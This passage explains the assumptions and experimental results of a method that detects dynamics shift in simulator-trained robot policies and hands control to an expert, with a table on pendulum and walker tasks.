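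For robots, the assumptions matter more than the size of the bound. Someone must record an expert that already works under the new dynamics. There may be no such expert if the simulator-trained policy is meant to be the robot's first controller, although a person operating the robot remotely could sometimes serve as one. The basic guarantee also requires a deterministic expert that behaves the same in both environments. Goel and colleagues extend it to random policies and to experts outside the candidate set, with weaker bounds. None of these results limits how often the policy stops in the test environment, and under a large change it may stop in nearly every episode.

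The experiments used simplified versions of the algorithm with only 30 training demonstrations, and the expert took over whenever the policy stopped. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the original policy and the expert this setup closed in two simulated control tasks.

| Change in the test | Gap recovered | Handovers in training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
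| Two-legged walker with 40% of its motor torque | 51% | 1.6% |

On the pendulum, the chosen committee clearly beat one picked at random. On the walker, a random committee did about as well, so the benefit there came from checking for disagreement rather than from how the members were chosen. The committee's training mattered more than its selection. Members that had also learned to disagree on the test recordings recovered 51% of the gap, while simple copies of the policy recovered 16%.

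Smaller changes were harder to detect in time. With 60% of normal torque, or with wind, the method recovered only 11 to 14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of an episode it recovered nothing, because the states that followed looked like those in training. The experiments also allowed the expert to take over at any moment without penalty. A humanoid can't simply stop mid-stride, so a real one would need a fallback controller that can bring it to rest under the same unfamiliar dynamics.
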